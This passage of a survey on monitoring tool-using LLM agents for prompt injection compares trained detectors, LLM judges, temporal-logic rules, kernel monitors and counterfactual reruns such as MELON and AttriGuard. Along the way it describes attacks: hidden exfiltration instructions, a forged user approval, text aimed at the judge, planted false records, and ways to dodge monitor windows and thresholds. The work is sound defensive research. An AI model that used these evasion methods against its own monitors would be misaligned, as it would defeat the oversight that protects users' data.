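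According to Liu, such detectors learn the form of their training examples more than the attacks in them. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing new ones. The best detector in that test was trained on none of the 62 instructions, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with other instructions planted in them. This suggests that a detector like DriftNet may benefit more from training on runs of the application it will monitor than from a longer list of known attacks.

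### TrajAD: locating an agent's own mistakes

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a detector to find the step where a run goes wrong, but it covers the agent's own errors rather than attacks. These include faulty reasoning, wrong tool arguments, pointless loops and carrying on after the task is finished or has become impossible. TrajAD might flag a booking agent's unnecessary email as one of these errors, but nobody has tested it on injections.

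Its training data start from successful runs. Software picks a step, introduces an error there and has a language model write the rest of the run to match, so the error's location is known without manual labelling. The dataset pairs each altered run with its original, for a total of 63,484. This pairing makes it hard for a detector to succeed by recognising the task or the setting, which is how the lookup in AgentDrift succeeds.

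TrajAD is a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give a verdict and identify the first bad step. Its F1 was 0.818, compared with 0.704 for the same model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in locating errors much more, from 5.5% to 53.8%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and described the error in words that roughly matched the true description. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added the second condition because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without having identified the error. DriftNet's exact-match score checks only the step number, in a dataset where that number is much easier to guess.

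They also trained a version with no examples from one domain, tasks in simulated physical environments, and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 was almost the same as that of the version trained on all domains (0.831 against 0.838), but it located only 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5%. A detector that still recognises bad runs in a new application may therefore be much less reliable at identifying which step to undo.

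## Language models used as monitors

A detector trained on labelled attacks has to infer what an attack is from its examples. Developers can instead give a general language model a written definition, since it can already read whatever the agent reads. Some therefore use a second model, usually called a judge or guard, to check the agent's work.

The judge's prompt normally contains the user's request, the material to check and instructions for checking it. For the travel planner, the material might be the pages the agents have read and the pending email with the passport number, and the judge might have to decide whether the email serves the request for four days in Lisbon. The judge writes a verdict in a fixed format, often with a sentence or two of reasoning. Ordinary software then runs the call, blocks it or alerts a person.

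Whether a monitor should detect injections or unsafe actions matters most when an agent has resisted an injection. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) tells its judge to report an injection even if the agent ignored it. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) trains its judge to call an action safe if the agent handled the injection correctly.

### AgentWatcher: finding the influential text, then applying rules

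During a long agent run, the injection may be one sentence among thousands of words, and Wang and colleagues report that existing detectors perform much worse as the text grows. AgentWatcher therefore first finds the parts of the context that most influenced the agent's action.

It does this with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes when a language model processes a later one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the user's task, the retrieved text and the agent's action in a single pass. Software then scores each token of the retrieved text:

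importance of a token = sum of the attention weights from the action's tokens to it / (layers × attention heads × tokens in the action)

The sum runs over every layer and head. Because the weights can come from this separate model, the method also works for agents on closed models. In that case, it measures what influenced Llama's processing of the action, not the agent's own computation.

Single-token scores are noisy, and parts of a malicious instruction may score low. Models tend to gather the information in a passage at a few tokens, such as full stops, which then receive very high attention. AgentWatcher looks for these tokens with a sliding window of 10 tokens. It keeps the window with the highest average score, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, and repeats the search until it has three passages that do not overlap. If the planner's agents had read 10,000 tokens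 of web pages, the judge would receive 630 of them.

The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, reads these passages along with the action, a one-sentence summary of the task and a list of rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as text that diverts the agent from its task, requests for secrets or fake system messages. Further rules for agents with tools describe exceptions, such as instructions that the user's task requires. The judge outputs its reasoning, a yes or no answer, and a copy of any injected text it finds. If the answer is yes, the application can halt the agent and warn the user.

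Under one broad exception, content from a source that the user named counts as benign, so a user who asks the planner to read a particular hotel's page could exempt anything the hotel has hidden there.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentWatcher | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, two attacks | 22%, 22% | 1%, 0% | 73%, 71% |
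| InjecAgent, two attacks | 24%, 28% | 4%, 1% | Not measured |
| WASP, an agent that uses websites | 31% | 2% | 99%, 99% |

AgentWatcher reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to 1%, so it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked without a monitor. It had similar success with seven agent models on AgentDojo, where up to 48% of attacks had succeeded without it. These success rates do not measure AgentWatcher's recall or false positive rate.

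Disruption to harmless work was more visible on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, where no attack succeeded but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. In one false alarm, the user wanted a pencil set, and the inbox held a friend's email asking for a light bulb to be bought through the friend's own account. The judge flagged this harmless email as an injection, though an attacker could have sent the same text.

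Wang and colleagues also gave the judge the whole context instead of selected passages. This made almost no difference on AgentDojo, so the judge and its rules account for nearly all of the protection there. Selecting passages helped on some long documents. For example, it cut attack success from 10% to 3% in a code-completion test, but it changed nothing on two summarisation tests.

### StepGuard: judging each call before it runs

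StepGuard is a single model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to check every tool call. It reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the run so far and the pending call. It gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and also reports whether the run contains a source of risk and, if so, what type. It can therefore warn about a poisoned page while letting a harmless reservation go ahead.

Its training data, like TrajAD's, pair bad runs with good ones, which makes it hard for a model to succeed just by recognising the setting. For each unsafe run, Zheng and colleagues kept everything before the unsafe action and had a language model write two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. They also added a separate harmless run that uses the same tools.

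After the first stage of training, StepGuard judged 91% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69% of safe ones. A second stage used reinforcement learning and gave more weight to whichever group had the lower accuracy. This raised accuracy on safe examples to 78% but lowered it on unsafe ones to 86%.

| Test | StepGuard: accuracy | StepGuard: F1 | GPT-5.4: accuracy | GPT-5.4: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
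| Single actions, AgentDojo tasks | 95.7% | 0.930 | 93.9% | 0.903 |
| Single actions, openly harmful aims | 73.8% | 0.752 | 68.8% | 0.764 |
| Complete runs, average of three datasets | 83.0% | 0.833 | 83.0% | 0.844 |

When StepGuard guarded a live agent on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and completion of harmless tasks rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, completion of harmless tasks fell further, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

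People also labelled 100 complete runs from an unrelated dataset as safe or unsafe, based on what the agent had done. StepGuard caught 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe runs, a false positive rate of 24%. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that led to no unsafe action, which makes them harder than everyday traffic, but the rate is still far higher than the AgentDojo results suggest.

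### DreamGuard: predicting harm

Some harmful runs contain no obviously harmful step until the end. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Its monitor estimates where a run is heading before each action.

DreamGuard combines a language model with a small recurrent network. The language model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that stays frozen during training, turns the task, the latest observation and the pending action into embeddings of 2,560 numbers. The recurrent network updates a summary of the run as it proceeds and predicts how the pending action would change that summary. It uses the prediction to calculate the risk that the action will cause harm and the risk that the run is approaching harm.

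To teach the network to recognise an approach, Lin and colleagues gave the steps before the first harmful action a target that fades with distance:

target = exp(−(steps until the harmful action − 1) / 1.5)

The target is 1 for the last step before the harmful action, 0.51 for the second-to-last, 0.26 for the third-to-last and 0 for all earlier steps.

DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate risk passes one threshold, and holds it if a combined score, which includes recent averages of the longer-term risk, passes another. To set each threshold, it takes the highest score from each of n harmless runs and sorts these scores in ascending order. For a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 99 harmless runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th score. As with AegisUI's threshold, the target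 holds only for runs similar to those used to set the threshold.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

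On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. That test set may be very small, because every recall and false positive rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/27. On AgentDojo, the benchmark closest to this report's subject, DreamGuard flagged almost three in ten harmless runs. The DreamGuard paper suggests recalibrating the monitor on data from the application it will guard.

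A live test of DreamGuard used a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases, 40 of which involved prompt injection. With DreamGuard, 35 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely, compared with 9 without a guardrail. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, down from 49. With the next best guardrail, 32 unsafe cases ended safely, with no difference in completed tasks.

### SentinelAgent: overseeing a whole application

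These tests all involved one agent at a time. In SentinelAgent, the first module builds a graph of a multi-agent application from its traces as the agents run, and an oversight model analyzes the graph.

The second module analyses the graph. It checks permissions with fixed rules and meaning with ready-made language-model guards. IBM's Granite Guardian checks for jailbreaks and unfounded tool calls, while LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system, checks the messages between agents for injections. The module also compares the run with its library of risky paths. If a path matches, the module repeats the checks along that path with a lower alarm threshold, and if it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person. A third module writes the alert, traces an attack back to its entry point and recommends repairs.

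He and colleagues tried this on two applications. The first was an email assistant with three agents, which classify, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, an email disguised as a notice from the personnel department got the assistant to forward a malicious link to someone else. In another, the sender asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the calendar and described the user's dinner plans.

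SentinelAgent flagged both attacks. Each followed a route that harmless emails also take, so the evidence had to come from the message content, the recipient and the calendar details requested. The SentinelAgent paper also counts the step from the classifier to the responder as a deviation, but low-priority emails normally go that way, so that step alone would be weak evidence.

The second application was Magentic-One. A planted file contained the claim that it had to be run as a script to be read. The orchestrator passed the script to the agent that executes code, which ran it and uploaded a file of environment settings, which often include passwords, to an outside server. In a variant, the planted text contained instructions for the agents to write the script themselves. Their first attempt crashed, and the orchestrator had it repaired and run again. SentinelAgent traced the chain from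 the ambiguous instruction to the code execution and matched it to a stored pattern.

Case studies like these can show that the parts of a monitor work together and what evidence it uses, but not how often it would catch an attack or interrupt harmless work. He and colleagues report neither rate. They also chose the attacks and prepared the risk patterns for the same applications, so the results provide little evidence of how well SentinelAgent would detect unexpected attacks. The upload succeeds in the Magentic-One traces they published, so those traces do not show that SentinelAgent could have stopped it in time.

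### Reading meaning without a record of normal runs

The main argument for a language-model monitor is that it can judge a message's content. Wang and colleagues compare theirs with CaMeL, whose rules can restrict who receives an email. Such a rule would still allow an email to a permitted recipient if an attacker had added a phishing advertisement to the text. A language-model monitor can apply a written rule against promotional content.

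Developers can also use a language model judge before the application has produced any logs. When they add a tool, the judge may need only the tool's description, not a new set of harmless runs. But the quality of that description matters a great deal, as a production system at Uber shows.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a judge that checks users' messages and the agent's final replies against a written account of the agent's job. They tested it on their own benchmark, which covered four kinds of assistant. With only a general description of the agent, the judge was 85.7% accurate and approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of permitted requests, revised once after a study of the judge's errors, accuracy rose to 95.9% and wrongful approvals fell to 4.7%. The judge blocked about 4% of legitimate messages in both cases.

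Even the general description was enough to catch 92.6% of attacks, so most of the improvement came from requests outside the agent's job. A list of forbidden requests on its own reached only 71.2% accuracy. Uber has a language model draft its lists from the agent's code and product requirements. Uber then runs the guardrail on real traffic without letting it block anything, and adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. The judge can therefore start without a record of normal use, but it works better with one.

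### Cost and delay

A judge that can block an action makes the agent wait. The times below were measured on different hardware and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Monitor | What one check covers | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWatcher | A pending action and the text that influenced it | 8.2 seconds |
| StepGuard | A pending tool call and the run so far | 0.60 seconds |
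| Persona Guardrail | One user message or final reply | 0.095 seconds (median) |
| DreamGuard | A pending action and a summary of the run | 0.025 seconds |

Wang and colleagues answer the objection by proposing that operators list high-risk actions and run AgentWatcher only on those. A coding agent could read files freely but would wait for a check before running a shell command. This saves time but misses any attack that works through an unlisted action.

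StepGuard uses a smaller model to reduce the delay. An AgentDojo task needed 4.22 checks on average, which took 2.53 seconds in total, or 7.24% of the time spent on the task. That is a modest delay for an agent that already takes half a minute. DreamGuard saves more time by never generating text, but the AgentDojo results show that this approach can produce false alarms.

Uber needed its monitor to return a verdict within about a tenth of a second. Closed models reached over the internet could not meet that limit consistently, so Pal and colleagues compared open models on their own servers. The one they deployed approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of a general set of attacks. A slower model, which took 150 milliseconds, approved only 7% of the attacks and 96% to 99% of the legitimate requests. Uber accepted weaker detection in return for speed and fewer wrongly blocked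 customers. These percentages come from test sets. Pal and colleagues describe the error rates in production as very low.

### What the judge doesn't see

Persona Guardrail is fast partly because it does not inspect retrieved pages or tool calls. Pal and colleagues exclude indirect injection and memory poisoning from the threats they test. Like any filter between user and model, it would probably miss the passport theft. Uber's experience is therefore good evidence that a company can run a judge on live traffic, but not that the judge can stop indirect injection.

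A guard at the tool call has access to more information, but perhaps only from one agent's history. If StepGuard monitored the booking agent, it would receive the research agent's summary but not the hotel page it was based on. Zheng and colleagues say their tests do not fully cover interactions among agents.

SentinelAgent addresses this objection most directly, because its graph links the page, the summary and the email. Maintaining this wider view takes more resources, and He and colleagues concede that the overhead could be considerable in long or large runs. AgentWatcher argues that giving a judge the right text matters more than giving it all the text, and its tests without passage selection support that for a single agent.

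### The judge reads the attacker's text

A page that contains an injection can also mislead a judge that reads it. The planted file in the Magentic-One study included a forged exchange in which the user approved the script, and a judge reading the log would have to distinguish that exchange from real approval. He et al. acknowledge that SentinelAgent's language models are vulnerable to hostile input, although their threat model assumes that SentinelAgent itself stays uncompromised.

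Wang and colleagues tested this problem on the code-completion task. They surrounded the injection with text aimed at the judge, such as a false definition of prompt injection or a fake marker for the end of the untrusted text. AgentWatcher is likely to pass this text to the judge because it keeps the words around an influential passage. Four versions of this attack succeeded in 3% to 9% of cases, compared with 21% to 28% without a defence. Two automated methods, which repeatedly rewrote the attack based on the agent's and the judge's answers, succeeded in 6% and 8% of cases, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. Ordinary attacks on the same task had succeeded in 2% to 3% of cases.

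The judge therefore became easier to fool but still stopped most attacks. Wang and colleagues credit its remaining resistance to the markers at the start and end of the untrusted text. Those markers are themselves text and have the weakness David C describes. The task also involved no tools, so the result may not apply to a judge guarding an agent that can send email. DreamGuard is less exposed to this kind of attack because it doesn't write an answer that an injected instruction could dictate, though an attacker could still look for wording that lowers its risk scores.

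## Rules over sequences of actions and system calls

An injected instruction may change a language-model judge's verdict, but its wording doesn't affect a fixed rule. For example, a rule that forbids payments to unfamiliar accounts applies however an email is worded. The monitors described here use rules that people write in advance or that software derives from the user's request, whereas TraceAegis extracts its rules from normal logs.

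### Why a rule about one call is not enough

A travel-planning agent has to read the traveller's passport number to book a flight, and it has to send emails to confirm hotels, so a rule that banned either action would stop it from doing its job. If both actions are allowed, a rule that checks one call at a time may also let the agent read the passport number and email it to a stranger. The developer could restrict emails to a fixed list of recipients, but the list would not include the new hotels for each trip.

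In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless by itself. In one chain of requests that each sound like routine tidying, the agent compresses a document, deletes the original because a copy exists, and then deletes all compressed files to free up space, leaving no copy of the document.

Eight agents completed 91.2% of these attacks on average. However, the attacker in these tests was the user, and the agent received an invented history in which it had already carried out the earlier steps. The figure therefore does not measure how often an instruction on a web page could lead an agent through a whole chain.

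### Checking order and time

In runtime verification, a monitor checks a stream of events against rules about their order and timing. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos and colleagues, applies it to recorded agent runs, treating tool calls as events. The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, so they can refer to particular items, such as payees, and set time limits. MonPoly, an existing monitor, checks them.

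One rule for a banking agent allows a transfer only to a payee that has already appeared in the account's records:

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀p means "for every payee p", → means "requires", and ◆ means "at some point up to now". MonPoly searches for violations, which are transfers to p with no earlier record of p. The table applies the rule to two runs from the study that make the same three calls.

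| Call | Harmless run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Finds a supplier's invoice | Finds an injected request for payment |
| Look up past transactions | Returns the supplier's account, which becomes a known payee | Returns the same history |
| Send money | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account that appeared only in the email |
| Verdict | No alarm | Alarm |

Both runs end with the same type of call, so the monitor needs the earlier lookup to tell them apart. Checking such rules is fast. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in the study, while some language-model judges take several seconds to check one action.

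Developers can also check these rules before a run starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the agent's whole plan before any tool runs, which avoids having to undo half-finished work. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language for both finished logs and live calls.

### Replaying AgentDojo and STAC

Kekatos and colleagues also wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. They replayed runs that others had recorded, so the monitor could raise alarms but not block anything.

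| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is wide, from 22% to 38%, because there were only 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suited to picking out runs for human review, not to blocking actions.

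In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call. This figure may overstate how much warning the rules give, because any alarm on an attacked run counts as a detection, even if the user's own request triggered it. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, so payments the user wanted could have triggered some of the early alarms. On travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

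AgentDojo barely tested the rules' main advantage, their use of history. The user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody approves any actions and the rules flag every risky action they recognise. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same results.

STAC contains few approvals, but one of them shows another weakness of the monitor, which can miss an attack that includes an apparent approval. In chain 395, the agent calls a tool whose name suggests confirming a deletion, then deletes the item. The monitor treats the first call as an approval and raises no alarm, although every chain in STAC is an attack.

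The payee rule depends on history. On banking tasks, a broader rule that flagged every unapproved financial action caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs, while the payee rule caught 70.0% and flagged 24%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 of the broader rule's alarms and added none.

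An attacker can exploit this reliance on history by planting false records. Kekatos and colleagues added one line, formatted like a bank record, that named the attacker's account. The rule then accepted the account as a known payee in 94% of the attacked runs it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then failed in every run, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get around the rule.

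Rules can also set time limits, such as requiring consent within the 24 hours before an export. None of the attack benchmarks records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues tested these rules only on logs they had written themselves. They also tested the five general rules on R-Judge, a collection in which most of the harm lies in what the agent writes. The rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, so they are nearly useless for detecting that kind of harm.

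### Rules across several agents

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same logic and monitor inside live multi-agent applications. It checks both tool calls and messages between agents before they go through. Agents communicate by filling in fields that the developer has defined, not by sending free text, so a rule can block a message or hide one field, such as a patient's phone number. Another rule allows messages to patients only if an agent has queried the patient database within the past hour.

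No simulated attack succeeded against Maris in three applications, including a group of travel agents, and enforcement added an average delay of 4.87%. According to Kekatos and colleagues, each application had only 20 synthetic queries. The attacks also violated privacy rules the applications already had, so the result does not show what would happen with an attack that no rule covers.

The order of events is harder to establish when agents work at the same time. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may merge new code only after another agent's tests have passed. A later test fails, but the first agent decides to merge before the message reporting the failure arrives. A central log would show the failure before the merge, even though the merging agent could not have known about it.

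In Bollig's method, each agent tracks which of the other agents' events it could have learned about, and the monitor checks the rules against only those events. Bollig proves that the monitor applies the rules correctly but does not test it on attacks. In a travel planner, this kind of check could let the booking agent pay before it received a warning that the researcher agent had already sent.

### ChainWatch: following an attack through six stages

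*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes a monitor that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and receives every tool call and response. The monitor would turn each call into 20 numbers that record, for example, whether the call reads or sends data, how sensitive its arguments are, and whether the response contains text that looks like an instruction.

A hidden Markov model then assigns the call to one of six stages adapted from the promptware kill chain: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. The model infers the hidden stage from the call's features and the probability that one stage follows another.

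Five written rules check the stages of the last ten calls. Two of them block the pending call, one when the agent is about to send out data it read within the previous five calls and the suspected attack is at a late stage, and the other when the call is a late configuration change. The other three only warn a person, for example when the stage jumps by two or more.

In one scenario, a coding agent lists a developer's repositories (reconnaissance) and reads a public issue containing planted instructions (injection). It then opens a private file (escalation) and tries to publish its contents (exfiltration). ChainWatch would block that last step.

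ChainWatch is only a design. Narayan and colleagues traced five scenarios through it on paper, using illustrative values, so it has no measured detection or false positive rate. In a scenario about stolen WhatsApp messages, the only rule they report firing is the one about jumps between stages. They describe the result as a critical alert, but under their definitions this rule only triggers a warning, so the messages could be stolen before anyone responded.

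Narayan and colleagues also expect that a rule about sensitive data moving across several servers could flag legitimate work. A travel planner, which passes a traveller's details to airlines and hotels, might trigger it constantly. An attacker who knew the length of the ten-call window could spread the attack over more calls, but they assume that attackers do not know it.

### ClawGuard: rules written for one task

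*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, judges each call separately but uses much narrower rules. It combines fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on reading stored passwords and keys, with rules specific to the task. A language model derives the task rules from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, so injected text in a tool's output cannot influence them. The user reviews the rules, and ordinary software then allows or denies each call, or asks the user if the rules don't settle it.

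If a user asks an agent to summarise three blog posts and save the result, the rules might let the agent access only the blog's address and one folder. If a post tells the agent to send a private key to another site, the resulting call breaks both a task rule and a fixed prohibition.

| Benchmark | Where the attack hides | Attacks that failed, no defence | Attacks that failed, ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
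| SkillInject | Files that teach an agent new skills | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | MCP tool descriptions | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools and their responses | 75.9% | 94.2% |

These figures are averages over five models and include attacks that the model itself refused. On AgentDojo, every attack failed with ClawGuard, but 96% to 100% failed without it, so that test provides little evidence of how well the rules work.

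Zhao and colleagues report how much of its normal work the agent could still complete, but not a false positive rate. The figure was 87.4% if the user refused every request for approval and 95.1% if the user could approve up to three actions per task. The security tests refused every request, so the defence figures in the table apply to the same condition as the 87.4%. A user who approves some actions may also approve an attack. Without approvals, the agent kept only 78.5% of its usual performance on web tasks, which often lead to sites that the user never named.

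Six SkillInject attacks succeeded repeatedly because they required no suspicious call. One was an instruction for an agent reviewing websites to skip the review and give a high score to any site about sustainable energy.

### ARGUS: following data through the operating system

A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which monitors the system calls of an agent and every process it starts.

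ARGUS captures the user's request, and a language model lists the files and addresses named in the request and what the agent may do with each. Software removes anything from the list that does not appear word for word in the request. The agent may also work in its project folder and contact sites that the administrator has approved.

ARGUS lets most file reads go ahead immediately but holds operations that could do damage elsewhere, such as sending data over the network or changing files outside the project. It first looks for an exact match with the permissions, then works out the file's real location or the site's address and checks again. If neither check is conclusive, a small language model compares the operation with the request, so ARGUS is only partly a rule system. If nothing authorises the operation, ARGUS kills the process responsible, and the agent can continue its task.

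ARGUS connects separate actions by marking any process that reads sensitive data. The mark spreads to files the process writes, programs it starts and processes it passes data to. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a test, and an injected instruction makes one process read a cloud password and pass it to another for upload. The second process carries the mark even though it never opened the password file. A marked process also loses its automatic permission to contact approved sites, so an attacker can't rely on that permission to send the password through one of them.

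### ARGUS on the ORBIT benchmark

Kashyap and colleagues tested ARGUS on their own benchmark, ORBIT, in which an agent runs real shell commands. ORBIT has 43 harmless scenarios and 126 attack scenarios, with the attacks divided into nine groups. Each successful attack leaves a particular file or network event, so the scoring does not depend on ARGUS's alarms. They ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

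| Agent's model | Attack success, no ARGUS | Attack success, ARGUS | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 61.9% | 37.3% | 27.9% |

The attack figures are totals over all 126 scenarios, calculated from the published results for each group. Most of the paper's totals appear to leave out the 15 scenarios in which the attack first tries to shut ARGUS down, which is why the paper gives only 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 without ARGUS. With ARGUS running, the paper's average defence success rate is 74.1%, and the recalculated average is 74.0%. None of the attacks shut ARGUS down.

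ARGUS worked best when an attack caused unusual system activity. On GPT-5.1, it reduced successful command-execution attacks from 15 of 15 to none. It did much worse against instructions hidden in files, search results and web pages; 53% to 80% of those attacks still succeeded on every model except Claude Opus 4.7. These attacks use the same system calls as ordinary tasks, so more depends on the language model's judgement.

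ARGUS's false alarms varied with the agent's model, even though its settings stayed the same. With GLM-5.2, all five harmless web runs triggered an alarm. The agent still completed 97.6% of its tasks, probably because ARGUS usually stops one process rather than the whole run. In the same tests with GPT-5.1, the agent completed 77.0% of its tasks under CaMeL and 98.2% under ARGUS, and CaMeL also had a slightly lower defence success rate.

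ARGUS can follow data only within one agent's family of processes. If a travel planner's research and booking agents run as separate programs and share a database, ARGUS cannot connect a page the research agent read to an email the booking agent sends.

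## Tests of what caused an action, and probes of the model's internal state

A log of tool calls or system calls records what an agent did, but not why. If a travel-planning agent emails a hotel, the call can look the same whether it was prompted by the user's request or by a sentence hidden in the hotel's web page. Some monitors look for the cause by rerunning the agent's model on altered input and checking whether it makes the same choice. Others read the model's internal state while it processes the text.

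### MELON: rerunning the agent without its task

A hijacked agent depends more on the injected text and less on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test. Their software takes the user's task away and checks whether the model still chooses the same action. If it does, the content is probably driving the choice. The test has five steps, which MELON repeats every time the agent is about to act:

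1. The agent's model reads the user's request and the tool results so far, and proposes its next tool calls. The calls wait.
2. The software joins all the tool results into one text and drops the user's request and the earlier actions. In their place it puts a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The same model reads this masked version. If it proposes any tool calls, the software stores them without running them.
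4. The software turns every waiting call and every stored call into an embedding, and measures how similar they are: similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|), where u and v are the two embeddings.
5. If any pair scores above 0.8, MELON stops the run.

For example, a single-agent travel planner might read a hotel page with a hidden instruction to email the user's passport number to an outside address. In the masked run, the model has no trip to plan and can act only on the hidden instruction, so it proposes an email to that address. If the real run proposes an email to the same address, the two calls match, even if the messages are worded differently, because MELON compares only the recipients of emails. A hotel reservation in the real run has no match because the page contains no instruction to make one.

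MELON keeps the stored calls in the comparison for the rest of the run because the real agent may finish some of the user's work before it turns to the attacker's, whereas the masked run goes straight to the injection. Raising an alarm whenever the masked run proposes any call would stop runs in which the real agent had resisted the attack.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced average attack success across four types of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, 66 of 97 instead of 78. MELON flagged nine of the harmless runs, a false positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu, Yang and colleagues regard these alarms as warnings about a real risk. That view is reasonable, since anyone who can edit those instructions can control the agent, but the user's task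 still isn't completed.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call, for example when the agent's written answer was meant to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. In another 15%, the agent reused information it already had in the real run but called a tool to fetch it in the masked run, so the calls didn't match.

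The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It can run in parallel with the real one, which limits the delay.

The paper's title also describes the defence as provable. The proof covers a version that averages the verdicts of n masked runs with different neutral instructions. If harmless actions have an average score μ below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, this bound is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. It assumes that errors in the masked runs are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text a hundred times. The version tested on AgentDojo uses one masked run.

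### AttriGuard: rerunning it with weaker content

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test. Its monitor keeps the user's request but weakens the influence of any instructions in the content. If the agent still chooses the same action, the monitor attributes the action to the user and allows it.

They define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the content on a tool call c:

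control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the content as it arrived, and p₀(c) is the probability after reading a version that has the same facts but cannot steer the agent. In an invented example, a hidden instruction raises the probability that the agent sends an email from 0.01 to 0.90, so the control effect is log(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. If the content only raises the probability of making a reservation from 0.85 to 0.90, the effect is about 0.06.

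Closed models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a substitute. A language model rewrites each tool result, turning code-like data into plain sentences and instructions into descriptions of what the text says. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The agent's model then decides again, given the same request and past actions but the rewritten results.

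If the second decision includes the same tool with the same arguments, the original call runs. If it doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a language-model judge decides whether the call fits the user's task. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, then continues.

The real run keeps the original text because rewriting loses details. When the agent worked only from rewritten results, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal method.

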